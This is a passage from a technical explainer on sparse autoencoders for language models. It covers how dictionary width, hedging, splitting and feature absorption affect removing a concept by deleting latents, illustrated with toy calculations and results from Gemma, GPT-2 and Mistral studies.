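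The rule is based on three SAEs at one layer of one model, and applying it to a billion live latents means extrapolating to more than 80 times as many as the largest SAE had. The names were all single words, which are easier to count than mentions of a concept such as deception, but some counts were still wrong ("lead" is also a verb). The SAEs' training text also closely resembled the model's, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a rare concept lacked a latent because it was rare in the SAE's training text or because it was rare in the model's.

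The rating was also fairly generous. A latent described as responding to mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman, barely counted as a latent for Feynman, and a latent that covered only part of a concept barely counted as a latent for that concept. The rule therefore estimates the dictionary size at which a latent for the concept first appears. The dictionary may need to be much larger before deleting that latent removes the concept cleanly.

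A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the latents "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. Deleting the city would then damage the model's representation of other large cities or of the rest of the state.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that the rule may come from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as common as the first. If the most common features get latents first, an SAE with N live latents has none left for features below a frequency proportional to 1/N. The rule would then depend on how feature frequencies are distributed. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes artificial data with a flatter distribution, in which even the rarest of the 16,384 features fire on roughly one input in 2,000. Applied literally,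 the rule would predict that an SAE with only 4,096 latents has one for every feature, which is impossible. So at best the rule holds for natural text and is not a general law about SAEs.

### Later evidence on rare concepts

Later work mostly bears on the rule indirectly. SynthSAEBench makes a similar assumption without testing it. Chanin treated the 4,096 most frequent features as the ones a 4,096-latent SAE has room for.

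*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from a collection of labelled bird photographs, where none of the four images retrieved for the rare attribute "purple underparts" showed a bird with that attribute. This fits the rule, but it is a single case. The study also found that even an untrained SAE matches more concepts as its dictionary grows, because more latents produce more chance matches. After subtracting this effect, some designs peaked at 512 latents while others kept improving up to 2,048. A rising count of matched concepts is therefore weak evidence that a wider dictionary has found more of them, unless the count is corrected for chance.

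The rule also refers to live latents, and their number can grow much more slowly than the width. *ELROND* (2026) trained SAEs on gradients from an image generator for the concept "monster". Increasing the width 32-fold, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, raised the number of live latents only about sixfold, from 1,497 to 9,228. Anthropic's 32-fold increase produced about 11 times as many live latents. Neither ratio is a fixed limit. ELROND used only 50,000 gradients for one concept, and the training changes by Gao and colleagues kept most latents alive.

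*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that larger SAEs trained on the same data will retain a growing set of features already found by smaller ones, and that SAEs trained on different data will share the features most common in both. Testing the second prediction could help separate the two kinds of frequency that Templeton and colleagues could not tell apart. The result matters because *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposed training SAEs on specialised text for rare concepts, which can only help if the SAE's own data makes a difference.

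### One latent for a dog and its leash

When an SAE has too few latents for all the features, the latent for a common concept may also contain part of another concept. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trace this mixing, which they call feature hedging, to the reconstruction error. Each latent should ideally represent one feature, but the SAE can lower its average error by adding some of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

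A small example shows what it does to removal. Let f₁ be "dog" and f₂ be "leash", with both directions orthogonal and of length 1. Half the inputs are f₁ and half are f₁ + f₂, so a leash never appears without a dog. The SAE has one latent and no biases, and it uses the same direction d, also of length 1, for encoding and decoding. Its reconstruction of x is therefore (d·x)d, and its squared error is ‖x‖² − (d·x)². Writing d as cos θ f₁ + sin θ f₂ gives an average error of

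$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \cos^2\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2\right) = \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\cos 2\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\theta$$

This is smallest when tan 2θ = 2, or θ ≈ 31.7 degrees, so the best direction is about 0.85 f₁ + 0.53 f₂. Its average error is 0.19, compared with 0.5 for the correct dog direction, f₁. Adding inputs with neither a dog nor a leash would not change the best direction, since the SAE reconstructs them perfectly for any direction.

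The latent fires on every dog and on nothing else, so it would get a perfect score on a detection test for dogs. The table shows the effect of setting it to zero and adding the reconstruction error back. The first number in each pair is the amount of dog and the second is the amount of leash.

| Input | Latent value | Amount subtracted | Result | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: (1, 0) | 0.85 | (0.72, 0.45) | (0.28, −0.45) | (0, 0) |
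| Dog with leash: (1, 1) | 1.38 | (1.17, 0.72) | (−0.17, 0.28) | (0, 1) |

For the dog without a leash, the removal leaves 0.28 units of dog. It also does harm by subtracting 0.45 units of leash from an activation that had none, and the resulting negative amount may have no meaning in the network. For the dog with a leash, it removes slightly too much dog and 72 per cent of the leash. There is no other latent to choose instead.

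### Hedging in toy models

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on two orthogonal features, f₁ and f₂, in a 50-dimensional space. Feature f₁ fired on a quarter of the inputs, and they varied how often f₂ fired with and without f₁.

| Relation between the features | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is on | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is off | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ only |
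| f₂ requires f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ plus some f₂ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ plus some f₂, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ minus some f₂ |

In the second case, the latent contained about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁. The method used for the dog and the leash gives nearly the same ratio, 0.24, when a leash appears with one dog in five, even though the trained SAE also had biases.

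The sparsity penalty discourages mixing only when the features are positively correlated and f₂ sometimes appears without f₁. In that case, a latent for f₁ that includes some f₂ also fires when f₂ appears alone, and the penalty discourages the extra firing. If f₂ never appears without f₁, or if the correlation is negative, mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

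Adding a second latent fixed the mixing in the two correlated cases. But when f₂ requires f₁, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption, in which the general latent stops firing on some examples of its concept. Widening the dictionary is therefore a more complete fix for hedging when features only tend to occur together than when one is a special case of the other.

### Hedging in language models

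Since no one knows a language model's true features, Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding latents to a trained SAE. They trained the SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to one copy, and trained both versions on another 250 million. If the old latents contained parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the features have latents of their own. The hedging degree is the average difference between the old latents' decoder directions in the two versions, measured along the directions of the new latents, minus the amount expected for 64 random directions.

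They applied this to layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs ranging from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was especially high at 4,096 latents and below, and it fell with width but never reached zero. Part of this fall may come from the measure itself. Sixty-four new latents equal half of a 128-latent dictionary but only 0.1 per cent of a 65,536-latent one, where they can affect only a small share of the old latents. The average would then be low even if many old latents were still mixed with missing features. The result is good evidence that hedging occurs in real SAEs, but weaker evidence of how quickly extra width reduces it.

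Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and it came to fire on links to CSS files, which control how a web page looks. The existing latent whose component along the new latent's direction shrank the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in these links but also in links to other kinds of file. The original SAE had apparently stored part of the CSS-link feature in the more general "rel" latent. Deleting that latent from the original SAE would therefore also have removed part of the model's representation of CSS links.

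A latent can cover two meanings for reasons other than too little width. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) counted latents that fire about equally for two senses of the same word. Across five layers, they made up 18 to 32 per cent of the active latents in an SAE with 32,000 latents and 22 to 33 per cent in one with 128,000. Many of them may represent the word itself, which both senses share. If so, they are not hedging, and a wider SAE should not split them. They are still a problem for anyone who wants to remove only one of the senses.

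### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0 too low also mixes features, even if the SAE has a latent for each one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest toy model has five orthogonal features, each firing on 40 per cent of the inputs, so on average two fire at once. One of them, f₀, tends to fire with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features all picked up some of f₀. When f₀ tended not to fire with the other features, those latents picked up a negative amount of it, and when f₀ was uncorrelated with them, they picked up none.

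Deleting a latent can add a little of a concept to the activation if the latent contains a negative component of that concept. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together.

Reconstruction error is again the cause. If a dog and a leash appear together and only one latent can fire, that latent has to represent both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso work through the same half-and-half mixture of inputs with two latents and an L0 of 1. With the second latent fixed at f₂, the average error is 0.5 if the first latent is pure f₁ and 0.25 if it is an equal blend of f₁ and f₂. They also prove that with any number of orthogonal features, an SAE without biases can reduce its error by moving away from the correct features whenever L0 is too low.

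Reconstruction error can favor an SAE with the wrong features over a correct one. In a larger toy model with 50 features, 11 of which are on at a time, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Every latent in the trained SAE mixed features. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. Starting too low also had a lasting effect. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training never fully recovered, whereas one whose L0 came down from 20 did.

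For language models the evidence is less direct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Sparse probing worked best at an L0 of around 200. Below that, the decoder directions overlapped more, as they had in the toy models when latents shared parts of the same features. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate that the right L0 is 200 to 250, but most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100. In some layers the overlap barely changes over a wide range of L0, so it is more useful for detecting an L0 that is too low than for finding the best value. There may not be a single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed cleaner while others seemed more mixed.

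Earlier, Chanin and colleagues found that L0 had only a minor effect on the hedging degree compared with width. The two results are compatible because the hedging degree detects features that move out of old latents when new latents are added, but it can miss mixing between features that already have latents.

If a wider SAE also has a higher L0, its latents may be cleaner for that reason alone. Matching L0 may not make the comparison fair either, because the right L0 depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that are on at once. These latents still contained parts of the missing features. With the full 50 latents, the right L0 was 11. Comparing the two widths at 7.6 would therefore favor the narrower SAE, and comparing them at 11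 the wider one. It is safer to test each width at several L0 values and check whether the same width does better both at matched L0 and when each SAE is at its own best L0.

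## More latents: one concept divided among several

A larger dictionary gives separate latents to some concepts that a smaller one had merged, but many of the added latents cover more specific versions of concepts that already had a latent. This replacement of one general latent by several specific ones is called feature splitting.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes examples of both outcomes from early work at Anthropic. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, that concept was divided among three latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Deleting base64 from the larger SAE therefore requires finding all three. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found latents that added new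 concepts to the dictionary, representing individual chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent. Anthropic's public summary of that work gives lithium as an example.

### Why finer latents lower the loss

The earlier example of the dog in the park has 3 units of "dog" and 2 units of "park" at right angles, plus a small remainder that we ignore here. With λ = 0.4 and one latent per concept, the latents have values of 2.8 and 1.8. The squared error is 0.08 and the penalty is 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.84, so the loss is 1.92.

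Adding a "dog in a park" latent that points in the same direction as this activation lowers the loss. The activation has length √13, about 3.61, so the new latent takes the value 3.41 and the other two can stay at zero. The error is 0.04 and the penalty is 1.36, so the loss falls to 1.40. The penalty is smaller because the diagonal of a rectangle is shorter than two adjacent sides together. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but a combined latent still helps them by freeing one of the k places for something else in the activation.

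In a dictionary of fixed width, the combined latent takes a place that a missing concept could have had. Without a latent, a concept of 3 units adds 9 to the squared error whenever it appears. With one, it adds 1.16 to the loss, which is 7.84 less. The "dog in a park" latent lowers the loss by only 0.52 each time, so it reduces the average loss more than a latent for the missing concept only if dogs in parks are more than about fifteen times as common as that concept. Many everyday combinations are that much more common than a rare name, which would explain how one SAE can have finely divided latents for common concepts and none for some London boroughs.

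Leask and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square then activates two of them. A wider SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. Three properties with ten values each would need 30 separate latents but 1,000 combined ones, so only a much wider dictionary has room for the combined latents.

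Removing "blue" takes one deletion in the six-latent dictionary but three in the nine-latent dictionary, and each of those three also removes the shape. Completeness therefore requires finding more latents, and isolation is worse even when the operator finds them all.

### One latent for every input

In the limiting case described earlier, L0 is 1 and a vast dictionary gives every input its own latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this arrangement minimises the standard loss when there are enough latents. As in the example of the dog in the park, if two latents with different directions are active on an input, a single latent aligned with that input can reconstruct it equally well at a lower penalty.

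The best dictionary is sometimes much narrower than this. Inputs can share a latent if they lie on the same ray from the SAE's bias, so that they differ only in strength. With a bias of zero, (3, 2) and (6, 4) can share a latent, but (3, 2) and (2, 3) cannot. Inputs very close to the bias need no latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, only four latents were active, one for each arm.

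Splitting therefore stops when every ray has its own latent, regardless of the number of concepts. For example, if dogs and parks appear together in proportions that vary from input to input, these two concepts produce almost as many rays as there are inputs.

Dorrell also gives a test for whether one more latent could lower the loss. In the notation used here, it could if some input has a reconstruction error longer than λ/2, the shortfall that a single, perfectly aligned latent leaves. With λ = 0.4, the limit is 0.2. The separate dog and park latents each fall short by 0.2, so an input containing both has an error of length 0.28, and a combined latent could still lower the loss.

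Real SAEs are far from this limit. The widest Gemma Scope SAE in the earlier table has one latent for about every 15,000 tokens of its training data. But splitting without any underlying structure can start long before every input has its own latent. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with two true features, where the points form two round clouds in 100 dimensions. At every tested penalty weight up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 latents, built at random without using the sample, had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best possible dictionary with two latents. The additional latents presumably describe some of the random scatter within each cloud, which is real variation in the data but does not correspond to any concept.

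### Stitching a wide dictionary into a narrow one

To find out how much of a wider dictionary is new, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, which is 1 to 128 times the 768 dimensions of the model's activations. Each SAE used the same sparsity penalty and was trained on 300 million tokens.

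| Width (latents) | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

L0 barely changes in dictionaries of 3,072 latents or more, so the better reconstruction comes from the wider dictionary, not from more active latents per token.

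Their method, stitching, takes a latent from a wider SAE and adds its output to a narrower SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the narrower SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent repeats information that the narrower SAE already captured, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they use the similarity of decoder directions as a shortcut. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the narrower SAE is at most 0.7. Bussmann and Leask tested this shortcut in an earlier write-up, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by adding each latent from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768, one at a time.

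| Class by similarity | Lowered the error | Raised the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 | 879 |

By this rule, 43 per cent of the wider SAE's latents are novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the narrower SAE, which is for words such as "suggest" and "note", has a cosine similarity to it of only 0.35. When the "make sure" latent is active, the narrower SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other text, and the wider SAE's is 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrower SAE lowered its error by almost 10 per cent.

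The rule is much less reliable for reconstruction latents, because about a third of them also lowered the error despite resembling existing latents. Similarity varies continuously, as Shi and colleagues point out, so any threshold is partly a matter of choice. Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs.

Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same width but with different random seeds, 94 per cent of the latents in one had a close match in the other. When they compared an SAE with 768 latents to one with 1,536, only 57 per cent of the wider SAE's latents had a close match in the narrower one.

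Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts rather than be added alongside them, so Leask and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions and swapped a whole group at a time. Individual swaps usually increased the error slightly but almost always reduced the number of active latents. This supports the loss-based explanation that finer latents mainly make the description sparser.

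Bussmann and Leask also built hybrid dictionaries by collecting only the novel latents from SAEs of increasing width and retraining the decoder. A hybrid with about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, the hybrids also use many more latents per token, which lowers the error by itself, so we can't conclude from this comparison that more than half of the widest dictionary is refinement. One hybrid with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288.

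### Taking a latent apart

Some latents in the wider SAEs were similar to several latents in a narrower one, as a "blue square" latent would be similar to both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent. Leask and colleagues investigated this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a network's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It used about four meta-latents to describe each direction.

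The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. Its answer was correct for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

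The meta-latents also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the closest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction was only slightly worse. Many latents in a wide dictionary therefore seem to combine concepts that a narrower dictionary represents separately. If so, deleting the Einstein latent would also subtract some "science" and "German" from the model's activations on text about Einstein.

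However, the meta-SAE explains only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and whatever is specific to Einstein may be in the other 45 per cent. Shi and colleagues also note that the method uses only decoder weights and doesn't test activations or interventions. It shows that the directions share components, but not that the network builds Einstein from them.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is likely to give a complete list of indivisible features. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

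### True features or arbitrary cuts

One explanation of splitting is that the fine latents are the network's true features. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would recover these features. The single base64 latent would then combine three features that the network represents separately, and a wider dictionary would describe the network more accurately. An observation in the comments on the stitching post fits this view. The SAE with 768 latents had one latent for weekdays, the SAE with 49,152 had separate latents for individual days, and the direction of the weekday latent was close to the average of the individual days' directions.

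Anthropic's researchers later became more cautious, reporting in a Transformer Circuits Thread update that they kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that these were the true ones. They added that feature splitting made this less surprising.

The rival explanation is that the network's structure is coarser, and the SAE splits it into pieces. These pieces could be combinations of features, like the blue square. Dorrell credits Till (2024) with the argument that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features instead of individual features.

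The pieces could also be parts of one feature that occupies several dimensions, as Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose. Suppose a feature can point in any direction within a plane. If only one latent may be active at a time, keeping the error within 10 per cent takes 16 evenly spaced directions, counting opposite directions as one. Keeping it within 5 per cent takes 32. If two latents may be active, two directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general lower bound on the number of directions N:

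$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

Here d is the dimension of the feature, k is the number of latents that may be active for it (fewer than d), t is the length of the activation, ε is the permitted error, and C is a constant that does not depend on ε. For a five-dimensional feature and one active latent, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 16. In the plane example, where the divisions fall is arbitrary, because rotating all 16 directions together would work equally well. Separate latents for Monday and Tuesday could also be divisions of this kind, since language models appear to arrange the days in a ring.

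Allowing more active latents does not remove the incentive to split a concept. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that under the standard penalty, adding a direction can lower the loss even if the dictionary already has a perfect set of basis directions. The proof assumes ideal latent values rather than those from a trained encoder, and it does not cover TopK.

In Dorrell's theory, splitting can also be optimal when one concept includes another. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another is active. The dictionary therefore cannot have both a "dog" latent that fires on every dog and a "labrador" latent, because the second would fire only when the first did. One stable alternative is a separate latent for each kind of dog and no general one. Another is feature absorption, in which the general latent does not fire on labradors. Independent concepts such as dogs and parks can keep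 separate latents, at least until the dictionary has spare latents for their combinations.

Dorrell tested the condition on about 14 million pairs of latents from a GPT-2 SAE and found no violations on text like the SAE's training data, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and Dorrell derived them for an idealised dictionary without the limits of a trained encoder.

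Even if GPT-2 has a general "dog" feature and adds a "labrador" feature to it, the best dictionary will still split dogs into separate latents for breeds. Finding such latents is therefore weak evidence about how the network represents dogs. Testing whether they affect the network's output differently would give better evidence. In one reported case from GPT-2 Small, at least ten latents divide up a property with only two possible values, the position of a name in a sentence. Each latent fires on a small set of prompts with no obvious meaning in common. Shi and colleagues looked for a study that had tested whether these latents have different roles and found none.

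### Finding all the pieces

A divided concept is harder to delete under both explanations. Suppose a wide SAE has five latents for different kinds of French text instead of a general latent for "written in French", and every French input activates exactly one of the five.

| Latent | Share of French inputs | Untouched after deleting this latent and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| French news | 40% | 60% |
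| French fiction | 25% | 35% |
| French law | 15% | 20% |
| French recipes | 10% | 10% |
| French chat | 10% | 0% |

Deleting the top latent, the news latent, leaves French at full strength in 60 per cent of French inputs, because the latent is already at zero on them. Clamping it to −100 whenever it fires, as Farrell and colleagues did with their latents, would leave the same inputs unchanged. An average over all French text can hide this failure. If French is equally strong in every input, its average strength falls by 40 per cent, the same as if the edit had weakened French by 40 per cent in every input.

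The operator must therefore find all the pieces, and the usual ranking makes the small ones easy to miss. Suppose each of the five latents has a value of 5 on its own share of French text and zero elsewhere, and each decoder direction has a dot product of 0.8 with the French probe. The attribution score uses average values, so latents that cover less text score lower, and the five score 1.6, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. A latent for accented letters that averages 2 units higher on French, with a dot product of 0.3, scores 0.6. Deleting the top five latents would then remove the one for accented letters and leave the one for either recipes or chat. A tenth of French text would be unaffected, and the model would probably handle Spanish text worse.

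The ranking also depends on the choice of examples. If the labelled French texts contain no recipes, the recipe latent scores zero and does not appear in the ranking. An operator can guard against this by collecting examples of every kind of French text and checking the removal on each kind separately. This is feasible when the latents have recognisable meanings, but much harder when they resemble the ten latents for a name's position.

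Real concepts can be divided among many more than five latents. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents from an SAE for Mistral-7B, another open language model, because they responded to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the model's representation of months accounted for only 28 per cent of the 77 latents' total activation on those names. An operator who deleted only those 12 could easily leave much of the concept behind, although the share of activation is not the same as the share of the concept.

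Deleting every latent that carries part of a concept removes the whole concept, but it can also remove other concepts. Suppose the French news latent adds 0.8 units of "French" and 0.6 units of "news" for each unit of its value. At a value of 5, deleting it removes 4 units of French and 3 units of news. If the other four latents are similar blends, deleting all five also removes much of what marks each text as fiction, law, a recipe or chat. The division is useful only for a narrower target. For example, deleting a single latent could remove French legal text and keep the rest of French, which would not be possible in a dictionary with only one latent for French.

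## More latents: exceptions in the latent for a general concept

When a wide SAE splits French among latents for news, fiction, law, recipes and chat, an operator can see the split because no single latent appears to represent French as a whole. But a wide SAE can also have a latent that seems to cover the whole concept yet doesn't fire on some cases, because a more specific latent fires on them instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Deleting the general latent then seems to remove the concept completely, but the concept remains in the cases where that latent didn't fire.

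### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues studied a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. The prompt gives a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and the model must then supply the first letter of a new word. The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B's activations at the new word, then compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs that had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

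For most letters, one or two latents clearly matched the probe's direction, but no SAE classified the letters as well as the probes did. The letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones, while those in SAEs with a high L0 fired on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones.

One SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that appears to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of correct cases on which it fires. The latent does not fire on the token "short", even though the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

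The decoder direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues zeroed the latents one at a time and measured the model's score for the letter S minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the S direction from the "short" latent's decoder direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

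Ordinary feature splitting is easier to spot. In a layer 0 SAE, the letter L has one latent for lowercase and another for uppercase, and a classifier that uses both does clearly better than one that uses either alone. By contrast, the "short" latent improves a classifier for S on only a handful of tokens, and anyone looking at the texts that activate it would conclude it represents a word.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours exceptions

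Let f₁ be the parent feature, "starts with S", and f₂ the child feature, "short". Both directions have length 1 and are orthogonal, and the child never appears without the parent. The activation is therefore zero, f₁ or f₁ + f₂. Chanin and colleagues consider a ReLU SAE with two latents, no biases, and weights that depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
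|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

At δ = 0, each latent represents one feature. As δ grows, the child latent writes more of the parent feature, and the parent latent fires less when the child is present.

| Activation | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | f₁ | 1 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂ | 2 − δ |

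The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so the error gives no reason to prefer one value over another. The sparsity penalty does. If p₁ is the probability that the parent appears alone and p₂ the probability that both appear, the average sum of latent values is

$$p_1 + p_2\,(2 - \delta)$$

It falls steadily as δ rises and is smallest at δ = 1, where the parent latent has become a latent for "starts with S but is not *short*".

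The proof compares only SAEs of this one form. As Shi and colleagues point out, it does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs features, and it assumes orthogonal features of fixed strength and decoder directions of any length. The last assumption overstates the incentive for absorption in many real SAEs. The child's decoder direction has length √(1 + δ²), and a longer direction lets a latent contribute the same amount to the reconstruction with a smaller value. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the child latent has to take the value √(1 + δ²), and the sum for f₁ + f₂ becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This sum still falls, from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1, so the incentive remains at a little over half its size.

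Full absorption also satisfies Dorrell's condition for an optimal dictionary, which the child latent breaks at every δ below 1.

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with four orthogonal features and four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four exactly. When one feature (the child) could appear only together with another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent feature, and the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs with both. The SAE had the right number of latents, so choosing the correct width does not prevent absorption. Width still matters because absorption requires a latent for the child. If a dictionary has no latent for "short", adding one can make the S latent stop firing on that word.

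Absorption can also be partial. In another run the strength of the parent feature varied from input to input, and the trained SAE gave these values:

| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The numbers fit the formula for decoder directions of length 1 with δ = 0.78, which gives 0.22 for the parent latent and 1.27 for the child latent in the second row. The child latent adds the two features in a fixed ratio, so it cannot adjust when the parent feature's strength changes. The parent latent fires weakly to make up the difference.

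The hierarchy does not have to be strict either. When the child feature appeared without its parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent latent had a value of 1.00 when the parent appeared alone but 0.67 when both appeared together, so δ was about a third.

Full absorption frees one of the k places in a TopK SAE, but partial absorption doesn't, because both latents are still active. Chanin and colleagues also found the absorption pattern in a toy TopK SAE with twelve features and an average of two active latents.

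### What a deletion leaves behind

The same two-latent SAE shows the effect on removal. Each pair below gives the amounts of the parent and child features left after the deletion, in that order.

| Latent set to zero | Parent alone: (1, 0) | Parent and child: (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | (0, 0) | (δ, 1) |
| Child latent | (1, 0) | (1 − δ, 0) |
| Both latents | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Cleanly removing the parent, "starts with S", would turn (1, 1) into (0, 1), and cleanly removing the child, "short", would turn it into (1, 0). If there is any absorption, no choice of latents to delete achieves either result. Deleting the S latent leaves δ units of "starts with S" in the word "short", and deleting the "short" latent removes δ units of "starts with S" along with the word. Deleting both removes the letter completely, but also removes what distinguishes "short" from other words. Removing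 the letter S everywhere this way would damage every word whose latent had absorbed it.

Adding back the reconstruction error makes no difference because the error is zero. If absorption is full, clamping the S latent misses "short" too, because the latent never fires on that word. If absorption is partial, the latent fires weakly on "short", and clamping it to −δ would cancel the letter exactly. But the same clamp would leave −δ units of S in every word that no other latent had absorbed.

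Attribution scores, which already rank the small pieces of a divided concept too low, are even less likely to reveal absorbing latents. Suppose the S latent has a value of 1 on 95 per cent of S tokens and a dot product of 0.6 with the probe, while the "short" latent has a value of 5 on three S tokens in ten thousand and a dot product of 0.12. The S latent scores 0.57 and the "short" latent scores 0.00018, about 3,000 times less, so any practical limit on the number of latents would exclude the "short" latent. Yet on those three tokens it contributes as much along the probe direction as the S latent does on other S tokens.

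Chanin and colleagues tried a related edit on Gemma 2 2B. They set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and gave the latent for another, randomly chosen letter its usual value. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the model often switched to the new letter. The effect varied widely around the average, with some tokens switching completely and others not changing at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if the model represents the first letter of some tokens unusually. The edit worked better with about 16,000 latents than with 65,000.

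### How the rate changes with width and L0

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first identified the main latents for each letter, adding a second or third latent whenever it raised a classifier's F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splits, such as uppercase and lowercase L, from counting as absorption. A token counted as absorbed if it met three conditions:

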